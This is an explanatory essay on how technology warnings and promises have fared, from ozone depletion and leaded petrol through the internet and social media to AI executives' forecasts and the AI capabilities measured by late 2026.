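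Anyone scoring the warning about ozone loss in 1984 might reasonably have judged it an exaggeration. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had reduced the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The next year, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The models had omitted reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which were speeding up the damage.

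Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to end it, with a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. A United Nations panel expects the Antarctic ozone layer to recover by about 2066. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was in a good position to sell the replacements, so the treaty faced less opposition than a ban on leaded petrol would have in 1925.

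### How many alarms were false?

The European Environment Agency covered the ozone layer and leaded petrol in the two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013). Its editors looked for hazards that had proved real and that governments had been slow to control, so the cases are useful for studying delay but cannot show how often warnings are right.

Critics said the first volume ignored false alarms. For the second, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and accepted only four as such. One was the American government's 1976 campaign to vaccinate the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, and a small number developed a paralysing illness. Another concerned saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats by a process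 that does not occur in people. The other two concerned food irradiation and a disease of maize.

Four out of 88 is not an error rate for warnings, because Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence had shown the hazard to be absent or very small. This excluded alarms that had led to no regulation and cases where scientists still disagreed. A definition that included every refuted warning would give a higher total. The list came from opponents of regulation, while Hansen and Tickner, who judged it, supported precaution. They did show that many of the critics' favourite examples were real hazards.

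*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes anyone began. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and food production per person rose, helped by new varieties of wheat and rice. People who give warnings often say afterwards that the danger passed because others listened. That is a fair defence of Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs and of President Kennedy's forecast about the spread of nuclear weapons. It doesn't work for Ehrlich, because he had said that emergency programmes would not prevent the deaths.

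### Panics about new media

The psychologist Amy Orben described a different kind of alarm in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In her account, a new medium becomes popular with the young, parents worry, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory of how media affect children. Before they can agree, a newer medium arrives and people worry about that instead.

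One of Orben's examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a code so restrictive that some of them went out of business. In 2012 Carol Tilley, a historian of libraries, compared the book with Wertham's case notes and found that he had altered and exaggerated what his young patients told him.

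Orben chose examples that illustrate the cycle and did not count how many fears about new media came true. Past worries about comics are no evidence that a later worry is mistaken. Television did no measurable damage to children's test scores, but it reduced voter turnout. Radio helped the Nazis once they controlled it. People worried about both media, but often about the wrong effect.

### Collingridge's dilemma

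David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. Leaded petrol was one of his examples. Once it was common, car makers designed engines that needed it and oil companies built refineries to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refineries.

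CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma well, since nobody could have justified controlling them in 1930. They fit the second half less well, because governments phased them out fairly quickly once they decided to. Leaded petrol fits the second half better than the first. Controlling it was slow and costly by the 1970s, as Collingridge said, but several scientists had already seen the need in 1925. They lacked proof, and the people who could have ordered the research did not. The dilemma describes a common tendency, and a government can make either half of it worse.

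Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised governments to assume that they would make mistakes and to favour technologies whose mistakes they could find early and correct cheaply. That meant keeping alternatives available and avoiding projects that were very large or took many years to build. The drawback is that large systems such as electricity grids are often cheaper to run than small ones, and nobody can test a grid by building half of it.

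### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress had already created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Emilio Daddario, who had promoted the idea as a congressman, became its first director. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, decided which studies to approve. The OTA then assembled a panel of experts and interested groups for each one. Its reports set out options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one, which helped the OTA keep the trust of both parties. It produced about 750 reports and other documents.

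Some reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) clearly affected decisions. In 1983 the OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the OTA on President Ronald Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, and judged the chance of a near-perfect defence too remote to guide national policy. The Defense Department asked the OTA to withdraw the paper, but the OTA refused. The United States never built the kind of shield Reagan had described.

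The OTA's own forecasts were not always good. In 1982 it concluded that Postal Service mail volume was likely to peak within ten years because of electronic messages. Volume kept rising until 2006. The OTA understood what electronic mail could do, but its date for the peak was about fourteen years too early.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, beginning with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said that other agencies could do the same work and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to affect votes. Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the law that created it, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

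## The internet and social media from 1990

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment just as the internet was opening to the public. In April 1995 the American government retired the research network that had carried much of the internet's long-distance traffic, and private companies took over. That August, shares in the browser maker Netscape more than doubled in price on their first day of trading. Some promoters promised that the internet would bring peace, as others had promised of the telegraph. More of them promised that it would free people from government, spread democracy, improve education for poor children and create an economy of small producers.

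### The promises

John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), he told governments that they had no sovereignty online and no methods of enforcement that people there had reason to fear. He expected online communities to govern themselves, with the Golden Rule as the only law they all recognized. China, the United States and other countries were putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", which he thought might work briefly but would fail once networks covered the world. He admitted to "characteristic grandiosity" in his covering email, but *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (Greenberg, 2016) reports that he still stood by the declaration twenty years later.

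In July 1997 a White House policy paper, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, also stated that the internet "empowers citizens and democratizes societies" and let entrepreneurs start businesses with less money. The writer George Gilder had gone further in 1994. He predicted that within ten years a networked computer would give every "household hacker" the productive potential of a factory owner and the reach of a broadcasting tycoon. He also expected networks to bring the country's best teachers to classrooms everywhere. In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, proposed giving the world's poor children $100 laptops.

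### What sceptics and insiders expected

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* gives a broader view of opinion than these manifestos. In 2003 Janna Anderson and 65 students gathered more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people had made between 1990 and 1995. The sample is not random, since the researchers began with a list of 200 prominent people. Elon University acknowledges that people who wrote whole books of predictions, such as Bill Gates and Negroponte, are slightly overrepresented. The project did not score the predictions.

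Anderson (2005) reported in *Imagining the Internet* that most of the speakers welcomed the new networks. They generally expected more civic involvement and better schools. But according to Elon University's summary, those who discussed surveillance and extremist groups mostly expected both to grow, and opinion was divided on whether the internet would polarise politics.

The warnings about privacy were accurate. Elon University has collected three of them. The novelist Tom Maddox wrote in a 1994 article that businesses and governments might profile everyone "in terrifying detail, almost casually", as a side effect of the software. Fred Weingarten, who ran an association of computing researchers, reported that many people expected privacy to be the network's "nightmare issue". Ellen Alderman and Caroline Kennedy predicted in 1995 that even people who never went online would have a profile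 there. In 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed to Congress that his company collected data on people who had never joined it.

Mitchell Kapor, Barlow's co-founder, and his colleague Jerry Berman were worried about privacy. In a passage from the early 1990s that Elon University has preserved, they predicted that people would not use the new technology unless they felt their privacy was protected, but billions of people used it anyway. The mistake mattered because if customers had avoided companies that collected too much data, there would have been less need for a law.

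Forecasters disagreed about whether communications monopolies would last. The lawyer Peter Huber predicted in 1995 that they "will not be seen again in our lifetime". In 1994, John Monberg, a graduate student, had argued that commercial pressure from companies would control information more than government censorship would. In the version Elon University holds, he expected whoever owned the single wire into the home to hold that power. Monberg was right that power would be concentrated but wrong about where. Google came to handle about 90 per cent of American searches without owning most of the wires, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly.

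Noam (1999), an economist who called himself an enthusiast, gave the most detailed political warning in *Why the Internet Will Be Bad for Democracy*. He argued that optimists wrongly assumed that whatever helped one citizen would help society when everyone had it. The first campaigner to use email gains an advantage, but once every rival uses it, politicians receive far more messages with no more time to read them, and campaigns have to spend more to be noticed. Noam expected political consultants to build databases on voters and send each voter a tailored message. He also expected like-minded groups to become more extreme, and foreign states to interfere in elections with misinformation.

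Some warnings also proved false. Elon University's *From the Ether* reproduces a column in which Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for linking computers, predicted that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. He argued that flat monthly fees could not pay for the capacity it needed. In 1997 he blended a copy of the column with water and ate it in front of an audience.

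### Who would be liable

President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on 8 February 1996, the date Barlow put on his declaration. Barlow was angry about the act's ban on indecent material online, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1997. Another part of the law gave online speech much of the freedom he wanted.

Congress was responding to two court decisions. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a libel on one of its forums, because it did not review the forum's content. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because it removed offensive posts. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating posts.

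The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, usually called Section 230, removed that incentive. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. The exceptions include federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even though a man had notified the company of false and damaging posts about him.

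Platforms policed copyright more strictly than libel or harassment because a different rule applied to it. Under a 1998 law, a platform that ignored a proper complaint about a pirated song could lose its protection and have to pay damages. It faced no such risk if it ignored a complaint about libel. Platforms therefore built elaborate systems to find copied music, while victims of harassment often had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

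Defenders of Section 230 argue that small websites could not survive without it, since even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the law gave companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, which makes it harder to end a case early. Masnick and Beadon attacked the ruling for that reason in *section 230*, their collection of Techdirt posts. The argument about small websites is convincing, but it does not show that the largest platforms needed the same protection, or that they needed it after they knew about a specific harm.

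### Privacy and mergers

The White House summarized the 1997 policy paper's first principle as "The private sector should lead," and Clinton directed federal agencies to follow it (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The paper forecast that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and American online retail sales alone were about $28 billion in 2000. The administration left privacy mainly to industry but promised to reconsider if companies failed to protect it.

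The government briefly reconsidered. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the data of children under thirteen. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, found that only 20 per cent of a sample of busy websites followed all four of its basic privacy principles at least partly. It asked Congress for a general privacy law, but its next chairman withdrew the request in 2001, and Congress passed no such law in the next two decades. By then companies had built their businesses on targeted advertising and had good reason to oppose one. Several people in the Elon archive had seen the need for a law in time, whereas David Collingridge's dilemma would suggest that it had become clear too late.

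Regulators were also lenient about mergers. Google bought YouTube in 2006 and the advertising company DoubleClick a year later. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Reviewers found it hard to object to the purchase of Instagram, which had thirteen employees and no revenue. Companies did not have to report many of their smaller purchases, and the Federal Trade Commission later counted 616 unreported deals worth over $1 million each by five large technology companies between 2010 and 2019. In 2020 the commission sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that the company, now called Meta, did not currently have a monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Nobody can know whether Instagram would have become a serious rival on its own.

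### Europe and China

The European Union had already passed a general privacy law in 1995, and in 2018 replaced it with the stronger General Data Protection Regulation. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology companies for European visitors just after the regulation took effect, but that Google's share of the market for these services grew. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues estimated that the regulation caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps, though not all, would have been worth having.

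European law also made platforms responsible for illegal posts once they knew about them. But Europeans mostly used the same American services, and European regulators had approved the WhatsApp purchase too. Europe's rules gave people more legal rights over their data but did not produce a different kind of internet.

China's government blocked Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites and required domestic companies to censor their users. The country now has large platforms of its own. The "guard posts" Barlow described have lasted thirty years there, although determined users can get around them with special software.

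Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news sites. When Chen and Yang also encouraged students to visit these sites for a few months, many kept reading them afterwards, learned more about politics and became more critical of the government. The censorship had worked partly because students did not know what they were missing. Barlow had assumed that people would look for forbidden information as soon as they could reach it.

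### The value of free services

Many of the internet's benefits are free and so hardly appear in national output. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published estimates of how much Americans would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answers were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, and people can easily name a large sum when nobody will pay it. For Facebook, the researchers told participants that they would carry out one choice in 200, and asked for proof that the person had stayed off the site. In 2017, the median user wanted about $38 to give up Facebook for a month. At that rate, a year would be worth about $450, while Facebook earned about $84 in revenue per user in the United States and Canada that year. This fits William Nordhaus's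 conclusion that innovators keep only a small part of the benefits they create, though Facebook kept far more than his average.

But the method has a serious weakness when people use a service partly because everyone else does. In a 2023 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 on average for everyone to leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. A student who leaves alone misses what friends are doing, so the $59 and $47 partly compensate for a loss that the services themselves create. This weakness matters much less for maps or search engines.

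### Jobs and small producers

Around 2010, new undersea cables brought fast internet to much of Africa. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen used the cables' arrival as a natural experiment in a 2019 paper covering 12 countries. They compared places close to the land cables that carried the signal inland with places further away, before and after the undersea cables arrived. Employment rose by 3 to 13 per cent in the connected places, depending on the survey, and workers with little schooling gained too. They found little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere.

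David Roodman re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that most of the result came from errors in the locations of people and firms and from Hjort and Poulsen's narrow definition of a connected place, which was one within 500 metres of a cable. Many of the surveys recorded locations too roughly to show whether someone lived that close. His criticisms are strong enough to leave the original figures unsettled. It is still plausible that fast internet created jobs in Africa, but the best-known evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared.

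The promise to small producers came partly true. Anyone can now publish a video or sell to strangers, as Gilder expected. But Mathias Bärtl found that 3 per cent of YouTube channels received about 85 per cent of views in the site's first decade. Independent sellers sell about 60 per cent of the items bought on Amazon, but the Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that many of them pay Amazon close to half of their revenue in fees. Amazon disputes this.

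Victor Couture and colleagues ran a trial in rural China, where a large company was opening terminals that let villagers buy and sell online. They randomly chose which villages in eight counties got a terminal first. They found little evidence that producers or workers earned more. The gains went to a minority of households, mostly younger and richer ones, that used the terminals to buy cheaper goods.

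### Laptops in Peru

Negroponte's project, One Laptop per Child, produced a sturdy laptop for about $190 instead of the intended $100. He had hoped governments would order more than 100 million within a few years, but they bought only a few million. Peru bought the most, about 900,000.

Julián Cristia and colleagues studied 319 small rural primary schools in Peru, most of which received laptops after a random draw. The number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. After about 15 months, children with laptops did no better in maths or reading, though they scored slightly higher on some tests of general reasoning. A later study with several of the same researchers followed 531 schools for ten years. The laptops had no significant effect on how many children finished school or went to university, and there was some evidence that pupils moved through the grades more slowly. Children became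 better at using computers, but not their teachers, who seldom used the laptops in lessons.

Hardly any of these schools had an internet connection, so the trial tested the effects of computers rather than the internet. In another experiment, in Lima, Ofer Malamud and colleagues gave some children laptops with fast internet at home and again found no improvement in maths, reading or school grades.

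Kimberly Rose, a researcher at Apple, warned in 1995 that putting computers in schools would change little unless teachers used them in new ways. A trial in Delhi supports this view. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian offered pupils free places at after-school centres, where software adjusted the lessons to what each child already knew and an assistant helped small groups. In under five months, the children who won places gained 0.37 of a standard deviation in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. Like *Sesame Street*, the centres based their teaching on what pupils needed to learn.

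### Democracy

Every year from 2006 to 2024, more countries became less free than became freer, according to ratings by Freedom House, an American research group. These ratings are enough to reject the prediction that the internet would spread democracy largely by itself, but they do not show that the internet caused the decline. Experts had also become more pessimistic by 2020. When Pew Research Center and Elon University (2020) surveyed technology experts, 49 per cent of respondents expected technology to mostly weaken democracy over the next ten years, and 33 per cent expected it to mostly strengthen democracy.

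In 2023 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and politics from around the world. They usually linked digital media with more political participation and knowledge, but with lower trust, more support for populists and more polarisation. The benefits appeared most often in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms in established democracies. Only a small minority of the studies used methods that could separate cause from correlation.

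In one of the strongest of these studies, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined maps of the spread of 3G mobile networks with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell in regions that gained mobile internet, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where newspapers and television were censored. People with mobile internet were also more likely to notice actual corruption, so part of the fall in approval reflected better information. Among opposition parties in Europe, however, only the populist ones gained votes.

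Social media also helped people to organise protests. In Russia, Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova compared cities where the social network VK had more or fewer early users, which depended partly on where its founder's university classmates came from. A 10 per cent increase in VK's reach raised attendance at the 2011 protests by 19 per cent. VK also slightly increased support for the government, so it seems to have helped protesters find each other rather than changed people's minds.

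It is much less clear whether social media caused America's growing polarisation. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. But the content of people's feeds can still affect how they feel about the opposing party. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues spent ten days varying how often people on X saw hostile political posts. Those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

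### Hatred and foreign interference

In 1995 Carlton Fitzpatrick, who trained federal police officers, predicted that networks would bring racists together and contribute to hate crimes. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz later studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook became more common, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users, but this difference largely disappeared during internet and Facebook outages. That change during outages is good evidence that Facebook itself contributed to the violence.

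Foreign interference also happened, as Noam had warned, but its effect is doubtful. Russian agents ran thousands of false accounts during the American election of 2016. Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 per cent of all exposure to posts from these accounts. They found no measurable connection between seeing the posts and changes in opinions or votes. Their study did not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

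Other effects on politics attracted less attention in advance. Edson (2019) quotes the political scientist David Karpf, who read 25 years of predictions in *Wired* magazine and found that the idea of politics becoming more dogmatic "was scarcely explored." Many people predicted the death of newspapers, but few considered what would happen to local elections. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin studied Craigslist, a website whose mostly free classified advertisements saved households money, as it spread across American cities. Newspapers that had depended on classified advertising to fund their reporting cut more journalists and covered less politics, and their readers became more likely to vote for the same party in every contest.

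### Leaving Facebook

In two large experiments, researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts before American elections. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited Facebook users and, of those willing to leave for $102 or less, randomly chose about a third to do so. In 2020 academics worked with Meta on a much larger version, which compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for one.

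| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | About 1,700 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Improvement in wellbeing, in standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Effect on polarisation | Views on issues less polarised | Close to zero | Close to zero |

These improvements are small, since an increase of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. In 2018, people who left Facebook gained an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They also knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

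The results do not settle how social media affects society. People who quit on their own still live among people who use it, and a month may be too short to reverse the effects of ten years of use. Everyone in these experiments knew whether they had quit, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

### Teenagers

Early critics worried about pornography and predators, but few expected ordinary conversations with friends to make teenagers unhappy. The computer scientist Alan Kay came close in 1994, when he remarked that people have no natural defences against fat, sugar, alcohol "or media" (Elon University, *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*). In a review of its later forecasts, Elon University (2020) reported that experts thought they had greatly underestimated the internet's effects on people's minds and emotions.

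The share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021, then fell to 53 per cent in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were the main cause of the rise, because it began as they became common and was largest among girls, who use social media more than boys do. He also argues that phones displaced sleep and time with friends.

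Other psychologists think the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their wellbeing. Haidt, Jean Twenge and colleagues replied that this calculation combined social media with television and girls with boys. They found a clearly stronger link with low wellbeing for girls who used social media heavily. That link could partly arise because unhappy girls spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changed the health of adolescents as a whole, though it could harm some of them.

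The best evidence on cause comes from slightly older people. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it reached their college, and that more of them said poor mental health had affected their studies. Facebook then had no videos or smartphone app, so today's services could be better or worse for teenagers. In the 2020 experiment, women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram. Both results make some harm to teenage girls likely, but neither comes close to explaining a rise of twenty percentage points in sadness.

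Governments have begun to act before researchers agree. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US House and Senate were still divided over whether to give platforms a legal "duty of care" towards young users. Australia had already gone further in December 2025, when it began requiring the main platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The companies closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. Children can still get around the rule, but if enough of them leave together, researchers will be able to study what happens when a teenager's friends are off social media too.

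## What AI developers promise and what has been measured so far

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser maker Netscape and now invests in artificial intelligence (AI), has made some of the broadest promises about it. The heads of the main AI companies, including OpenAI (which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022), Anthropic (maker of the rival chatbot Claude) and Google DeepMind, have given more numbers and dates. By December 2026, many of their capability forecasts had come true, but few of their social promises had reached their target dates.

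### Promises with and without dates

In June 2023, Andreessen predicted that AI would lower prices, raise demand and create new industries to employ the people it displaced, according to Fortune (2023). That October, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that more technology could solve any material problem, and that physical goods would become as cheap as pencils if intelligence and energy became "too cheap to meter". He gave no dates, so nobody can test these promises. He also denied being a utopian, but Meyer (2023) disputed this in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has the better case, because Andreessen expected technology to bring abundance to everyone and asked for little besides free markets.

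Andreessen's economic arguments have gaps. He argued that technology raises productivity and therefore wages, but wages did not rise with productivity when the power loom spread. He also argued that comparative advantage, the gain from specialising in what one does relatively well, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Even if it does, the work may not pay enough to live on. He cited William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the benefits they create, but the estimate does not show who received the rest.

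In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, might be "a few thousand days" away (Altman, 2024). Two thousand days from that date is in March 2030, and three thousand is in December 2032. He added that it might take longer, as VentureBeat reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* lists the benefits he expected, including personal assistants, customised education and help with health care. In his view, prosperity for all depended on making computing cheap and spreading its benefits widely. Cheap computing needs enormous investment, and TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was then trying to raise at least $6 billion.

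In June 2025 Altman published another essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. According to Aimuengheuwa's *Sam Altman Vision* (2025), he predicted AI systems that could produce novel insights as early as 2026. He also revived Lewis Strauss's phrase to promise intelligence "too cheap to meter". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) quotes him as saying the gains to quality of life would be "enormous". Even Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours faster growth, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. OpenAI's own *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundance as part of both its mission and the economic engine of its business.

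Altman has also compared AI with electricity. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, began with power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and acknowledged that many of the benefits arrived unevenly. The comparison supports public finance at least as well as it supports private companies, because most American farms got electricity only after the government began lending money for the lines. Altman and Pachocki also rejected complete automation as a goal, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

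The most detailed promises come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that powerful AI could achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He described powerful AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

Amodei started from the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and some come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn this bacterial defence system into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concluded that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He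 was very sceptical of a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei was less confident outside medicine. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, and he thought it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance. Most promoters of the telegraph and the internet were more optimistic about the political effects of those technologies.

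Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made his promises mainly in interviews. In 2025 he said on the American programme *60 Minutes* that ending disease might be within reach in about a decade. He also spoke of "radical abundance", but said that sharing it fairly was a political question.

| Source | Claim | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Physical goods as cheap as pencils | None | Free markets, cheap intelligence and energy |
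| Altman | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2032, or later | Enough computing power |
| Altman, 2025 | AI that produces novel insights | 2026 | None |
| Amodei | Cancer cases and deaths down by 95 per cent or more | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Laboratories and clinical trials keep up |
| Amodei | Human lifespan of about 150 years | The same | Reliable ways to measure ageing |
| Amodei | Cures for most mental illness | The same | Better tools for studying the brain |
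| Amodei | About half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries | The same | A huge effort by charities, companies and governments |
| Amodei | Growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries | The same | A "dream scenario" that needs willing governments |
| Hassabis, 2025 | The end of disease | About 2035 | None |

Some of Amodei's figures are more optimistic than his own assumptions support. He noted that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent cut would take 148 years. He also wrote that growth of 20 per cent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's current level in five to ten years. Reaching China's level of around $13,000 would take about twelve years, allowing for the region's population growth of about 2.5 per cent a year.

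Amodei's deadlines also have no fixed starting date. His five to ten years begin only once powerful AI arrives, just as Etzler's ten years to paradise began only after another event. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. The criticism fits Andreessen better than Amodei, who gave numbers and described the AI he had in mind. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, according to Fortune (2026). If so, the deadlines for his medical promises will fall between 2032 and 2038.

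### How executives write about AI

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tested how far such writing shows excessive trust in technology. He identified 19 executives and investors with power over AI, and found 32 essays, articles and book chapters by members of this group that discussed AI's effects on society. He then chose two texts by each of the seven people who had written the most, including Altman, Amodei, Andreessen and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

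Pérez-Urbina coded sentences under headings such as "utopian future". He counted the most important codes double and adjusted the totals for the length of the text. Six sentences that described technology as the driver of progress and four that treated a social issue as a technical one would add eight points to a 2,000-word text's score. He then subtracted points for sentences that expressed doubts or proposed non-technical solutions.

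The typical text leaned moderately towards faith in technology, but the scores varied widely. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of a much better future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai, for example, moved from slight scepticism in a 2020 article on regulation to strong enthusiasm in 2025. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks. In each of the other 13 texts, the author acknowledged risks and then justified them, played them down or offered a technical solution.

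The study is more useful for showing how these texts differ than for measuring what their authors believe. Two texts cannot establish a trend, especially when they were written for different audiences, as Pérez-Urbina warned. Hassabis and Elon Musk had published nothing that qualified. The scoring also counts any technical answer to a concern about AI as a sign of too much faith in technology, even when the concern is a security flaw that engineers can fix. The pattern of admitting a risk and then answering it appeared even in Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety, one of the most sceptical texts in the sample, so it cannot be used to tell evasive writers from serious ones.

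### Capabilities that arrived

Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 came true. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by an analyst writing as djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted results on the hundred open mathematical problems that papers mention most. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. AI did more than search for counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case. These made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

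Prices fell quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Companies still meter AI, but "too cheap to meter" has proved a much better description of AI, as Altman used it, than of electricity, as Strauss did.

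Some forecasts that gave dates were too early. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of computer code within three to six months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that it was doing so at Anthropic by the following January, but Anthropic is one company with unusually good access to the technology. Hassabis has moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence, which can do the full range of human mental work, to an earlier date. According to Lockwood, Hassabis once expected it to begin emerging between 2030 and 2035. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that he expected it within two to three years.

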